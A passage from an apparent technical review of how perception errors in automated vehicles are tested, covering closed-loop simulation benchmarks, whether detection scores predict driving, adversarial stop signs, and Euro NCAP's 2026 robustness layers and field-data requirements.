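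Li and Yang also show how the result depends on the car. At 14 m/s, a car that limits its braking to 4 m/s² for comfort needs about 30 metres to stop, while one that brakes at up to 6 m/s² needs about 20. For the gentler car, the worst place to miss an obstacle was 30 metres ahead, because the car would have hit a closer one anyway. The other car could still have avoided an obstacle at 25 metres. Even an unavoidable collision is less severe if the car brakes first, so a tester shouldn't ignore failures to detect closer obstacles.

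Li and Yang advise comparing scores only when they come from the same planner. This is awkward for a company that sells one detector to several manufacturers, but it can run two or three planners and check whether the detectors rank in the same order with each one.

### Letting the car drive in simulation

A planner-based score doesn't show what happens once the car carries out its plan. If the detector finds the lorry a moment later, the car may still have time to recover. A closed-loop simulation includes such corrections. With degraded sensors, each cycle has four steps:

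1. The simulator computes what the cameras and lidar would record.
2. The tester's program alters the data, for example by adding fog or blanking a camera.
3. The driving software turns the altered data into steering, acceleration and braking.
4. The simulator moves the car and the other road users, and the cycle starts again.

Many academic tests use the simulator CARLA. Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on it, has 220 test routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024). *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 44 types of situation, 23 kinds of weather and 12 towns in the benchmark's training data. If the test routes covered all 23 kinds of weather evenly, each kind would appear on fewer than ten routes, so testers should measure the effect of fog by driving the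 same routes with and without it. The test towns also appear in the training data, so the benchmark doesn't test driving in unfamiliar places.

The main result is the driving score,

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_j p_{ij},$$

where $RC_i$ is the percentage of route *i* that the car completes and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty factor. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the route's score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50. A car that stops safely halfway because it can't see also scores 50, before any penalty for the delay. A safety test should therefore report collisions separately.

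Results also vary by chance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the variation between runs of the same model at about 5 points. If that is the standard deviation, the tester needs about eight runs with fog and eight without to distinguish a 5-point difference from chance.

To isolate the effect of perception, the researchers in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) had a program that can't see other road users control the steering and target speed, so that only the braking depended on the detector. They compared five ways of running the detector, each in 465 simulated drives. After they excluded collisions that braking couldn't have prevented, as well as side and rear impacts, their own method had 2 collisions and the others had between 5 and 8. If two methods were equally safe, ten collisions would split at least as unevenly as 2 to 8 about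 11% of the time. The paper therefore presents the experiment as a study of braking behaviour, not a measurement of safety. Its method produced significantly fewer unnecessary hard-braking events than any of the others.

Some tests of degraded sensors use recorded data and score only the path the model plans. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) does this for vision-language driving models, and *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) does it on nuScenes for a model that plans directly from camera images. With only the front camera, the latter model's average position error rose from 0.59 to 0.68 metres, or 15%, but its predicted collision rate more than doubled, from 0.09% to 0.22%. With blank images, the error was 2.76 metres and the collision rate was 1.83%.

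### Whether detection scores predict driving results

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well common scores predict driving. They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, which gave 16 detectors. Each detector then drove 36 CARLA routes of about 1.5 km with the same tracker, planner and controller. The researchers supplied the lane and traffic-light information directly, so differences in driving came from the detectors and chance. These are the correlations, with signs removed, between each detector's average scores and its driving results:

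| Score | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Both planner-based scores predicted collisions less well than plain AP. These scores were simple distances between paths, so the result doesn't show whether PKL or TIP would do better. Giving nearby objects more weight raised AP's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, possibly because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

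The study supports using AP or NDS for rough comparisons between detectors. It doesn't establish that NDS is better than AP, because with only 16 detectors, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95. The two versions of each design also resemble each other, which weakens the evidence further. Schreier and colleagues caution that they used only one planner.

The detection scores also came from the same simulated drives as the collisions. A developer normally has a score from a separate dataset, recorded in other places by another car, and that score may predict driving less well. The researchers didn't degrade the lidar, so the correlations don't show whether a score on KITTI-C or nuScenes-C predicts driving in fog.

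Offline scores predict driving quality less well for complete driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a path or commands. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the average squared error in predicting an expert driver's actions was very weakly correlated with driving quality. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of one model on longer CARLA routes. The two scores that had looked best in the 2018 study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score.

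Aich and colleagues suggest that rare events are part of the reason. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so large errors in the few dangerous moments barely affect the average error. Distance from the human driver's path is also a poor measure of danger, because the same size of error can put the car in an empty lane or cause a collision, depending on its direction.

They propose giving more weight to errors in moments when the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they run the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and compute the variance $u_i$ of its outputs. With $L_t$ for the ordinary error measures, the new score is

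$$\text{UWE} = \sum_t \beta_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t\big],$$

where γ and the weights $\beta_t$ are adjustable. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. If the researchers tuned the weights on the same 82 models, part of that gain came from the tuning. They also drove a converted radio-controlled car around a pedestrian plaza. There, the ordinary average error correlated better with the driving score than the weighted version did.

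These studies compare driving models instead of detectors, so they don't contradict Schreier and colleagues. A more direct follow-up is *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), which proposes a score based on simple geometric constraints on 3D boxes and checks it against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) measures both AP and driving results for cars that share sensor data, with normal and faulty communication. The same design would also suit studies of fog and sensor faults.

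### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether altered stop signs that fool a detector also make a car run the sign. They printed signs from published attacks and filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each of four detectors found the signs in each distance band, then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller.

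The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of images on average, and the strongest did so in 71%. Yet the simulated car stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks worked mainly at long range, and by the time the car had to brake, the tracker had already picked up the sign. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, and the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of images between 15 and 20 metres. Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed an attack that took the whole driving system into account, and it raised the violation rate by around 70%, so the fact that the earlier attacks failed doesn't show that cars are safe from attack.

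With zero violations in 30 runs per detector for each attack, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. The simulation also dropped detections independently, but a sign that looks much the same in every frame may cause many consecutive misses, which a tracker can't bridge.

### NAVSIM, between recorded data and full simulation

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise that uses real sensor recordings but simulates a few seconds of driving. The software receives the data once and plans a path for the next 4 seconds. A simple model of a car follows that path, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. *BLUE* (2026) gives the size of the test set as about 12,000 samples. The score for each is

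$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12},$$

where *NC* measures the avoidance of collisions that are the car's fault, *DAC* whether it stays on the drivable area, *TTC* how well it keeps clear of imminent collisions, *C* comfort and *EP* progress. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and does everything else perfectly scores 0.92. If it causes a collision with another road user, it scores zero.

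A tester can add fog to the recorded images and count how many planned paths now end in a collision. This measures the effect on driving without rendering a whole town. But the software can't use later images to correct its plan, so the test ignores whether the detector would have found a missed pedestrian half a second later. Other drivers don't react either. If the car cuts in front of a van, the van continues as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve.

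Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published results for eight driving models on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between NAVSIM's score, PDMS, and Bench2Drive's driving score was 0.90. The older measure, distance from the recorded path, had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score in a set of seven models, where a perfect predictor would give −1. The collision part of PDMS had a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the progress part. Most models scored between 98 and 99 out of 100 on collisions, so those scores do little to distinguish them.

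The SafeDrive model had the best collision score but came fifth of eight on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also write that the Bench2Drive protocol used for this comparison reports slow driving separately from the driving score, so those penalties can't explain the result as stated. The eight models also differ in sensors, size and training data.

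*iPad* (2025) compares 20 versions of one model saved during training, which removes many of those differences. Its overall recorded-data score and its progress score were positively correlated with closed-loop results, but its collision scores were negatively correlated. The paper suggests this may be because other road users don't react in the recorded test. Safety testers should be cautious with this family of scores, because the collision scores are the worst predictors of the overall driving score. None of these comparisons used collisions alone as the closed-loop result.

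A later version, NAVSIM-v2, adds scenes in which the car starts from a shifted or rotated position (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). This tests whether the software can recover from a small error, though errors still don't build up over a whole journey.

### Models that output no list of objects

An end-to-end driving model is a network that learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or commands. Some, such as UniAD, also output detected objects along the way. A tester can't compute recall or AP for models that don't. Even when the detected objects a model outputs are accurate, its planning part may not use them.

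Open-loop scores, which compare planned paths with recorded ones, can hide the effect of perception errors on driving. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), earlier researchers found that removing the perception input barely changes the usual scores on nuScenes. The car's current speed and direction are often enough to predict its path for the next few seconds. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) lists AD-MLP among the models that looked competitive on nuScenes without perception. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, AD-MLP completed none of the routes without a violation, according to *Bridging Past and Future*.

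A tester can still measure how far away such a model reacts to something. One way is to create two versions of each scene, identical except that one has a pedestrian in the car's path, and find the greatest distance at which the pedestrian reliably makes the model plan to stop. The result is in metres, like the Perception Characteristics Distance for detectors. If the model reacts from 60 metres in clear air and 28 metres in fog, and the car needs 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h, the model can't be relied on to stop in time at that speed in that fog.

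This test doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and planned badly. To investigate, a developer can train a small additional network to find pedestrians from the model's internal signals. If it succeeds, the information was present, although the planning part may not have used it. If it fails, the information may be missing or in a form the small network can't decode.

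The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cautions that many claims comparing end-to-end models hold only for a particular benchmark version, set of sensors and controller.

### Cost, fault-finding and errors in the simulator

The case for module-level tests is largely practical. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute the detection scores for one model and three days to drive it through all the routes on one graphics card. At those rates, scoring a model on the 135 altered copies of a test set in nuScenes-C would take 9 hours, plus the time to run the detector, while simulated driving under the same 135 conditions would take 405 days. Module-level tests also help locate faults. They can show, for example, that a detector misses cyclists beyond 40 metres in rain, which a lower driving score can't show.

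Closed-loop tests are useful because they measure the consequences of perception errors, including recoveries and chains of small errors. But simulators are inaccurate too. Their fog may be too easy to see through, their lidar data may have too little noise, or their simulated drivers may give way too readily. Aich and colleagues note that CARLA doesn't yet simulate uneven surfaces such as potholes and brick roads. *DriveE2E* (2025) makes the traffic more realistic by rebuilding real junctions in CARLA and replaying movements recorded by roadside sensors, but the cars' cameras still receive computer-generated images.

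A tester can check a simulator by reproducing a few real runs in it and comparing the distances at which the detector finds the obstacle and the car starts to brake. If the detector finds a dummy from 60 metres in real fog but from 85 metres in simulated fog of the same visibility, the simulated collision rate is probably too low.

One way to reduce this problem is to measure detection with a real camera and simulate only the consequences, as the stop-sign study did. A developer can do the same for fog by recording when the detector finds a dummy on a test track, then replaying those results in simulation at many speeds. Replaying whole sequences of hits and misses is better than drawing each frame's result at random, because it preserves the long runs of misses that cause crashes.

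A sensible first step is to use recorded data to cover every condition and find where detection range approaches the stopping distance. The developer can then run the more resource-intensive simulations at those speeds and conditions, plus some chosen at random to catch failures that the detection scores didn't predict.

### Applying the same tests to drones

The correlations above come from road driving and a small ground robot, so they may not hold for drones, but the reasoning about speed still applies. In the earlier crane example, a drone needed 198 metres to avoid the crane at 33 m/s and 99 metres at half that speed. If haze cuts its detection range from 250 to 120 metres, it can avoid the crane only at the lower speed.

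For encounters with other aircraft, the risk ratio in ASTM F3442 already measures the consequences of perception errors. A developer can run the encounter simulation once with detection figures from clear air and once with figures from hazy air, then report how much the haze raises the risk ratio. The simulation has to include the drone's actual escape manoeuvre, because a late detection may leave time to descend but not to turn.

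When a search drone fails to detect someone, that person can be left behind. Suppose the detector finds 60% of people on one pass. If misses on two passes were independent, two passes would find 84% of people. But if the same haze or dark clothing causes both misses, the second pass may find nobody new. Testers should therefore fly the whole search pattern over volunteers and count how many the drone never finds. They can then check whether a second pass from another height or direction finds more people than repeating the first.

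## Testing whole vehicles on the track

On a test track, a real car with its own sensors, software and brakes drives towards a soft dummy, and instruments record whether it stops in time. The sensor data is real, unlike in closed-loop simulation. But if every car faces the same dummy at the same speed in the same weather, manufacturers can tune their cars to that test. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars star ratings, changed its crash-avoidance tests in January 2026 to make such tuning harder. The tests cover automatic emergency braking and steering in cars with a human driver, so they don't show whether a car can drive itself.

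### An easy test for sensors

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets baseline conditions that are much easier on sensors than those on most roads. The track must be dry, with no rain or snow falling and visibility of more than 1 km. Daytime tests need at least 2,000 lux of even light, and the car may not drive directly towards or away from the sun. The area within 5 metres of the car's path must be empty, apart from objects that belong to the scenario, such as parked cars that hide a child. The background must be plain, and the car may not pass under a bridge or an overhead sign.

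These rules help two laboratories get the same result for the same car, but they also leave out fog, glare and clutter. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues, 2026) explains that Euro NCAP's laboratories had seen cars behave inconsistently after minor changes to a test. A car tuned to a narrow set of conditions could score well and still do badly after a small, realistic change.

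### From four braking tests to 77 combinations

The 2026 rating has four stages, each worth up to 100 points, and a car needs a minimum score in every stage to reach a given number of stars. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* (2026). Euro NCAP divides those 60 points into three parts:

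- **Standard range (48 points, or 80%).** These are the basic combinations of speed and position for each scenario.
- **Extended range (6 points, or 10%).** These combinations are harder, for example because the car is faster or would hit only the edge of the target.
- **Robustness layers (6 points, or 10%).** Each layer adds one controlled variation to a standard test, such as a pedestrian who walks faster.

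Lane-departure tests are split in roughly the same way. Low-speed tests, such as pulling away from a junction, have wider ranges but won't have layers until 2029.

One scenario, in which the car follows another car that brakes, shows how much the tests have grown. According to Palao and colleagues, the old version had four test cases, which combined two following distances with two strengths of braking at one speed and one impact location. The new version has eleven speed combinations, from 30 to 130 km/h, and seven impact locations, which makes 77 combinations.

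The impact location is the point across the test car's width where the centre of the target would be if the test car didn't react. At 50%, the two cars are in line. At 125%, the centre of the car ahead is a quarter of a car's width beyond the test car's edge, so two equally wide cars overlap by a quarter of their width. The software has to decide whether a car that is mostly in the next lane is a danger.

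Euro NCAP assigns a colour based on the speed at impact. For a car driving at 60 km/h towards a stationary motorcycle, green means no impact, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20 km/h, brown up to 30 km/h and red anything faster. In the standard range, green receives 100% of the available credit, yellow 75%, orange 50%, brown 25% and red none.

The braking scenario is worth 2 points, with 1.6 for the standard range and 0.2 each for the extended range and the layers. Suppose a car averages 0.7 over the standard combinations, which earns 1.12 points. It avoids red in 80% of the extended combinations, which the protocol rounds down to 75%, for 0.15 points. The manufacturer claims six of the nine applicable layers, for 0.13 points. If tests confirm all this, the car gets 1.40 points.

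Layers count only if the car earns at least half the standard score in that scenario, in this case 0.8 points. A car that averages 0.45 would get 0.72 points for the standard range and nothing for its layers, even if it braked the same way in every condition.

### Two kinds of layer

Euro NCAP sorts the layers into two clusters:

| Cluster | Layer | Example | How Euro NCAP checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
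| Decision and control | Driver input | A person takes over from the steering robot 4 seconds before impact | Track test |
| | Target speed | A pedestrian walks 3 km/h faster | Track test |
| | Target acceleration | The car ahead brakes harder | Track test |
| | Starting position | A pedestrian starts a quarter closer to the point of impact | Track test |
| | Heading | A stationary car stands at an angle of 20 degrees | Track test |
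| Perception | Target type | A van replaces the car | Manufacturer's data |
| | Appearance | The target has another colour or shape | Manufacturer's data |
| | Weather | Rain, fog, dirt or ice | Manufacturer's data |
| | Sun glare | Low sun | Manufacturer's data |
| | Darkness | A daytime scenario at 1 lux | Manufacturer's data, track test on request |
| | Headlamp glare | A stationary car in the next lane has its lights on | Manufacturer's data, track test on request |
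| | Clutter | Bollards or a bin near the pedestrian's path | Manufacturer's data, usually with a track test on request |
| | Obstruction | Parked cars hide a child in a different way | Manufacturer's data, track test on request |

The list resembles a short public version of the triggering conditions that manufacturers identify under ISO 21448. No scenario uses all 13 layers.

Small changes in the first cluster can matter a lot. In the standard braking scenario, the gap is 1 second and the car ahead slows at 4 m/s². Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the car ahead reaches that deceleration at once, and the car under test can brake at 8 m/s². The car under test can then wait about 1.9 seconds before braking and still avoid a collision. If the car ahead slows at 6 m/s² instead, that time falls to 1.3 seconds. Keeping the deceleration at 4 m/s² but shortening the gap to half a second has almost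 the same effect.

The pedestrian's starting position works in a similar way. A pedestrian on the near side normally starts 4 metres from the point of impact and walks at 5 km/h. A car at 50 km/h travels ten times as far in the same time, so it is about 40 metres away when she sets off. With the layer, she starts 3 metres from that point, and the car is only about 30 metres away. Euro NCAP classes this change under decision and control, but it also gives the perception module less time to detect that she is moving.

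### Checking predictions by random selection

For the standard and extended ranges and the first cluster of layers, Euro NCAP checks a sample of the manufacturer's predictions:

1. Before any test, the manufacturer submits a predicted colour for every combination. It can base the predictions on simulation or simply claim them.
2. Euro NCAP randomly picks three to five standard combinations and two extended ones for each scenario, leaving out those with a red prediction.
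3. It also picks one decision-and-control layer from those the manufacturer has claimed, and the laboratory adds it to the standard tests.
4. If the car does worse than the layer allows, that layer fails for the scenario. The laboratory then repeats the test without the layer and leaves it out of the remaining tests.
5. If a layer fails in two scenarios with the same type of road user, such as pedestrians, it fails in all scenarios with that type.

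For some layers, the car must do at least as well as it does without the variation. For harder layers, such as stronger braking by the vehicle ahead, a result of any colour except red is enough. In the driver-input tests, the driver holds the car steady without concentrating on the target, and may look at a phone to avoid reacting to the target.

A manufacturer doesn't know which tests Euro NCAP will pick, so it can't prepare for only those. But three tests are a small sample. If a manufacturer's predictions are too optimistic for 10% of the standard combinations, three random picks will miss all of those combinations about 73% of the time. A layer can also go untested. Heading is one of four decision-and-control layers in each of the three scenarios where a pedestrian crosses straight ahead of the car. If the manufacturer claims all four and Euro NCAP picks one at random in each scenario,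 there is a 42% chance that it never picks heading.

Some claims don't get a regular track test because it would endanger people or equipment. These include all head-on collisions and the braking scenario with a car ahead going faster than 100 km/h. The manufacturer supplies simulations or its own track results for a random selection of these cases.

### What manufacturers submit for fog and glare

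For perception layers, manufacturers rely mainly on data from real roads. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has fields for the sensors and their positions, the distance driven, and the shares driven at night and on wet or snowy roads. It also covers the detection rate, classification accuracy and false brake activations. The manufacturer provides at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for every claimed layer and type of road user, and declares that the car's collision-avoidance strategy stays the same in those conditions.

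The requirements are loose. Manufacturers may leave out figures that are unavailable or commercially sensitive if they offer other evidence, and there is no minimum detection rate. Some loss of performance is acceptable as long as the function doesn't become completely unavailable and the manufacturer gives a technical explanation. Euro NCAP says it aims to judge whether the manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to validate the function, without comparing manufacturers' figures.

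Three clips can show that a car has detected a cyclist in fog, but not how often it does so. Even if the clips were a random sample, three successes out of three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. They are weaker evidence than that because the manufacturer chooses them. Manufacturers may also report a detection rate for the data they collected to train the perception module, and the template has no field for whether the module was trained on those images.

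These data affect the score. If a manufacturer claims every layer, about 4.3 of the 6 robustness points for frontal collisions come from perception layers and 1.7 from decision-and-control layers. About 3 of the 6 points come from target type, appearance, weather and sun glare, for which the protocol lists no track test. Euro NCAP depends most on the manufacturer for conditions such as glare and fog, which also featured in the Tesla investigation.

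Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" for these layers and call this a transitional measure. They argue that testers can't yet assess some perception conditions reliably and at scale on a track. Low sun, for example, is brief and changes by the minute, so two laboratories would struggle to give two cars the same glare. More physical tests would also cost more. The gradual introduction gives manufacturers time to adapt, and Palao and colleagues expect the layers to carry more weight in future.

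Waiting is harder to justify for conditions that testers can already reproduce. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives exact layouts for clutter, obstruction and headlamp glare. A laboratory can put four bollards a metre apart beside the road, or stand a second dummy 1 to 1.5 metres from the path of the walking dummy. In another layout, testers park the larger of two cars next to a child's path, so that the child emerges from behind it instead of from behind the smaller car, which has a lower bonnet. These tests are repeatable enough for Euro NCAP to require them on request, so it could also include them in the random selection.

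Random selection could work for field data too. Before the assessment, a manufacturer could submit an index of all its recordings in fog, and Euro NCAP could choose 100 encounters at random and ask for the car's output in each. The manufacturer would still have to be honest about the index, but it could no longer pick only the best clips.

Manufacturers also helped design the scheme, as members of the working group that developed it over three years with test laboratories and other experts. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a related project, VERDAS, which supports the use of robustness layers. Employees of Toyota, Volvo Cars and two insurers helped write the paper. Manufacturers know which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in tests that their cars can pass.

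Because so few points depend on robustness, a car can still get a good rating with little of it, as Palao and colleagues acknowledge. Older ratings don't include the layers. Euro NCAP assessed a record number of cars in 2025, partly because it had announced stricter tests for 2026, according to its *InReview 2025*. A buyer who compares a 2025 rating with a 2026 one is therefore comparing results from different tests.

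### Small changes that affected braking

While developing the scheme, Euro NCAP tried many test variations on four cars, which Palao and colleagues call A to D. Most tests used an adult running across the road from the far side or a stationary car ahead. The researchers added speed bumps, cones, parked cars and a cyclist who partly hid the pedestrian. They also changed the pedestrian's clothes and gait, turned the stationary car, and steered the test car in gentle waves.

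Some cars that did well in the baseline tests intervened much less after a minor change to the test. Palao and colleagues give three examples: traffic cones along the car's path, a car parked on the near side while a cyclist crossed from the far side, and objects that partly hid a pedestrian. For certain cars, turning the target slightly or rearranging the scene had a disproportionate effect. A cone beside the road doesn't make a pedestrian harder for a human driver to see, so a car that brakes less because of it has a weakness that the baseline test missed.

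In general, changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position affected braking more often than the perception layers did. The perception tests covered only variations that the team could stage on a track, so the results don't show that perception matters less on the road. Palao and colleagues describe the research as exploratory and qualitative, and say it is too early to draw strong conclusions about which cluster matters more. Four cars also can't represent all the models on sale.

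In the lane-departure research, the cars' behaviour was mostly stable, except when a change in the impact location meant they had to recognize an oncoming or overtaking vehicle earlier. Euro NCAP couldn't systematically measure how worn lane markings or darkness affected these systems, so it expects to learn this from official tests.

### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has tested the effect of pedestrians' clothing. In a study published in January 2025, it drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night, under several levels of street lighting. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing.

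Across all the tests, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. These totals combine all the outfits, so they don't show the effect of clothing. Comparing the outfits shows that reflective strips made the Honda and the Mazda brake less. Strips help human drivers because they reflect headlamp light and stand out against a dark background. The cars may have braked less because the very bright bands hid the outline of the body or made the dummy look unlike the people in the training data.

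The result applies to three models and one type of dummy, but it matters in practice because road workers and police officers who have to stand in traffic at night wear such strips. A test that uses only a dummy in ordinary clothes can't show whether a car will brake for them. Euro NCAP's scheme treats clothing as part of appearance, for which it relies on the manufacturer's own data.

### Measuring a camera and a radar separately

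In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues (2026) measured the sensors' output directly to study perception separately from the braking logic. Most of them work for IDIADA, a testing company in Spain, and one, Palao, is from Euro NCAP.

They fitted a saloon with one camera behind the windscreen and one long-range radar in the front grille. Both were automotive-grade sensors that output a list of objects. Robots drove the car through Euro NCAP's scenarios with other cars as targets, and satellite positioning measured the true distance to the target to within about 2 centimetres. The researchers then did the following for each sensor:

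1. Each time the sensor produced an output, they took the detected object closest to the target's true position.
2. They discarded it if the error was more than 5 metres and also more than 15% of the distance to the target.
3. They divided the range up to 150 metres into 10-metre bands and computed the detection rate, meaning the share of outputs that included the target, for each band.
4. They compared the detection rate and the errors in position and speed with and without each layer.

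The matching rule is lenient. At 100 metres, it counts an object 14 metres from the target's true position as a detection, so the detection rate has to be read together with the position error.

Darkness had by far the largest effect. At night, the camera detected the target much less often and was less accurate about its distance and speed. None of the layers affected the radar significantly, though a few caused small errors in position. For this pair of sensors, the radar could make up for some of the camera's losses at night if the braking software acts on a radar detection that the camera doesn't confirm.

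Turning the target also affected the camera, which detected turned cars less often at 100 to 150 metres and estimated their distance less accurately at shorter range. One likely reason is that the camera's software estimates distance partly from apparent size. A car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long looks about 3.2 metres wide when turned by 20 degrees. If the software mistook that whole width for the rear of a car facing straight ahead, it would place the car at little more than half its true distance. Good software distinguishes the side from the rear, but it has fewer pixels to work with at long range.

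Heading belongs to Euro NCAP's decision-and-control cluster, so this result makes the distinction between the two clusters less clear. Perez and colleagues conclude that testers can't completely separate perception from control. Euro NCAP can rate a car without separating them because it scores only what the whole car does, but an engineer tracing a failure can't rely on the clusters' names to tell which of the two caused it.

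The study left several conditions untested or unmeasured. When a car crossed from the side, neither sensor usually detected it early enough for the researchers to measure a layer's effect, because the camera's view was too narrow and the test car had no corner radars. The researchers didn't test weather or sun glare. They also didn't vary the type or appearance of targets, because manufacturers train their sensors to recognize real people and vehicles, while track tests use artificial ones. Euro NCAP's standard dummies have approved shapes and reflective properties. If a tester changes a dummy's appearance and the camera stops recognizing it, the dummy may simply no longer look like a person, and the camera might still recognize a real person dressed that way. Some of the same uncertainty applies to the IIHS results, though at least one system, the Subaru's, could recognize the dummy in nearly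 every run.

Perez and colleagues suggest that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning the braking logic instead of fitting more accurate sensors. Tuning would be cheaper because manufacturers pay for it once, while better sensors add to the cost of every car. The conclusion fits the results for the speed and position layers, but it is harder to reconcile with the camera's losses at night. It also doesn't extend to the weather and appearance layers, which they didn't test but expect to have a significant effect.

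### What the law requires

Palao and colleagues say that regulation concentrates on minimum performance and largely leaves out robustness. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, requires tests with cars, pedestrians and cyclists in good light and dry weather. Its clause on robustness mainly requires repeating the same test. The laboratory runs each test twice, with a third run if one fails, and the regulation limits the total share of failures. In other conditions, the system may perform less well but must not switch off or change its strategy unreasonably.

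The US standard, FMVSS 127, goes further in some respects. The version NHTSA issued in 2024 requires new cars from September 2029 to pass pedestrian tests in darkness as well as daylight. In the test with a braking car ahead, NHTSA can choose any gap from 12 to 40 metres and any deceleration from 0.3 to 0.5 g, so manufacturers can't tune a car to a single value. But the standard doesn't require tests in fog or low sun, with clutter beside the road, or with a pedestrian in reflective clothing.
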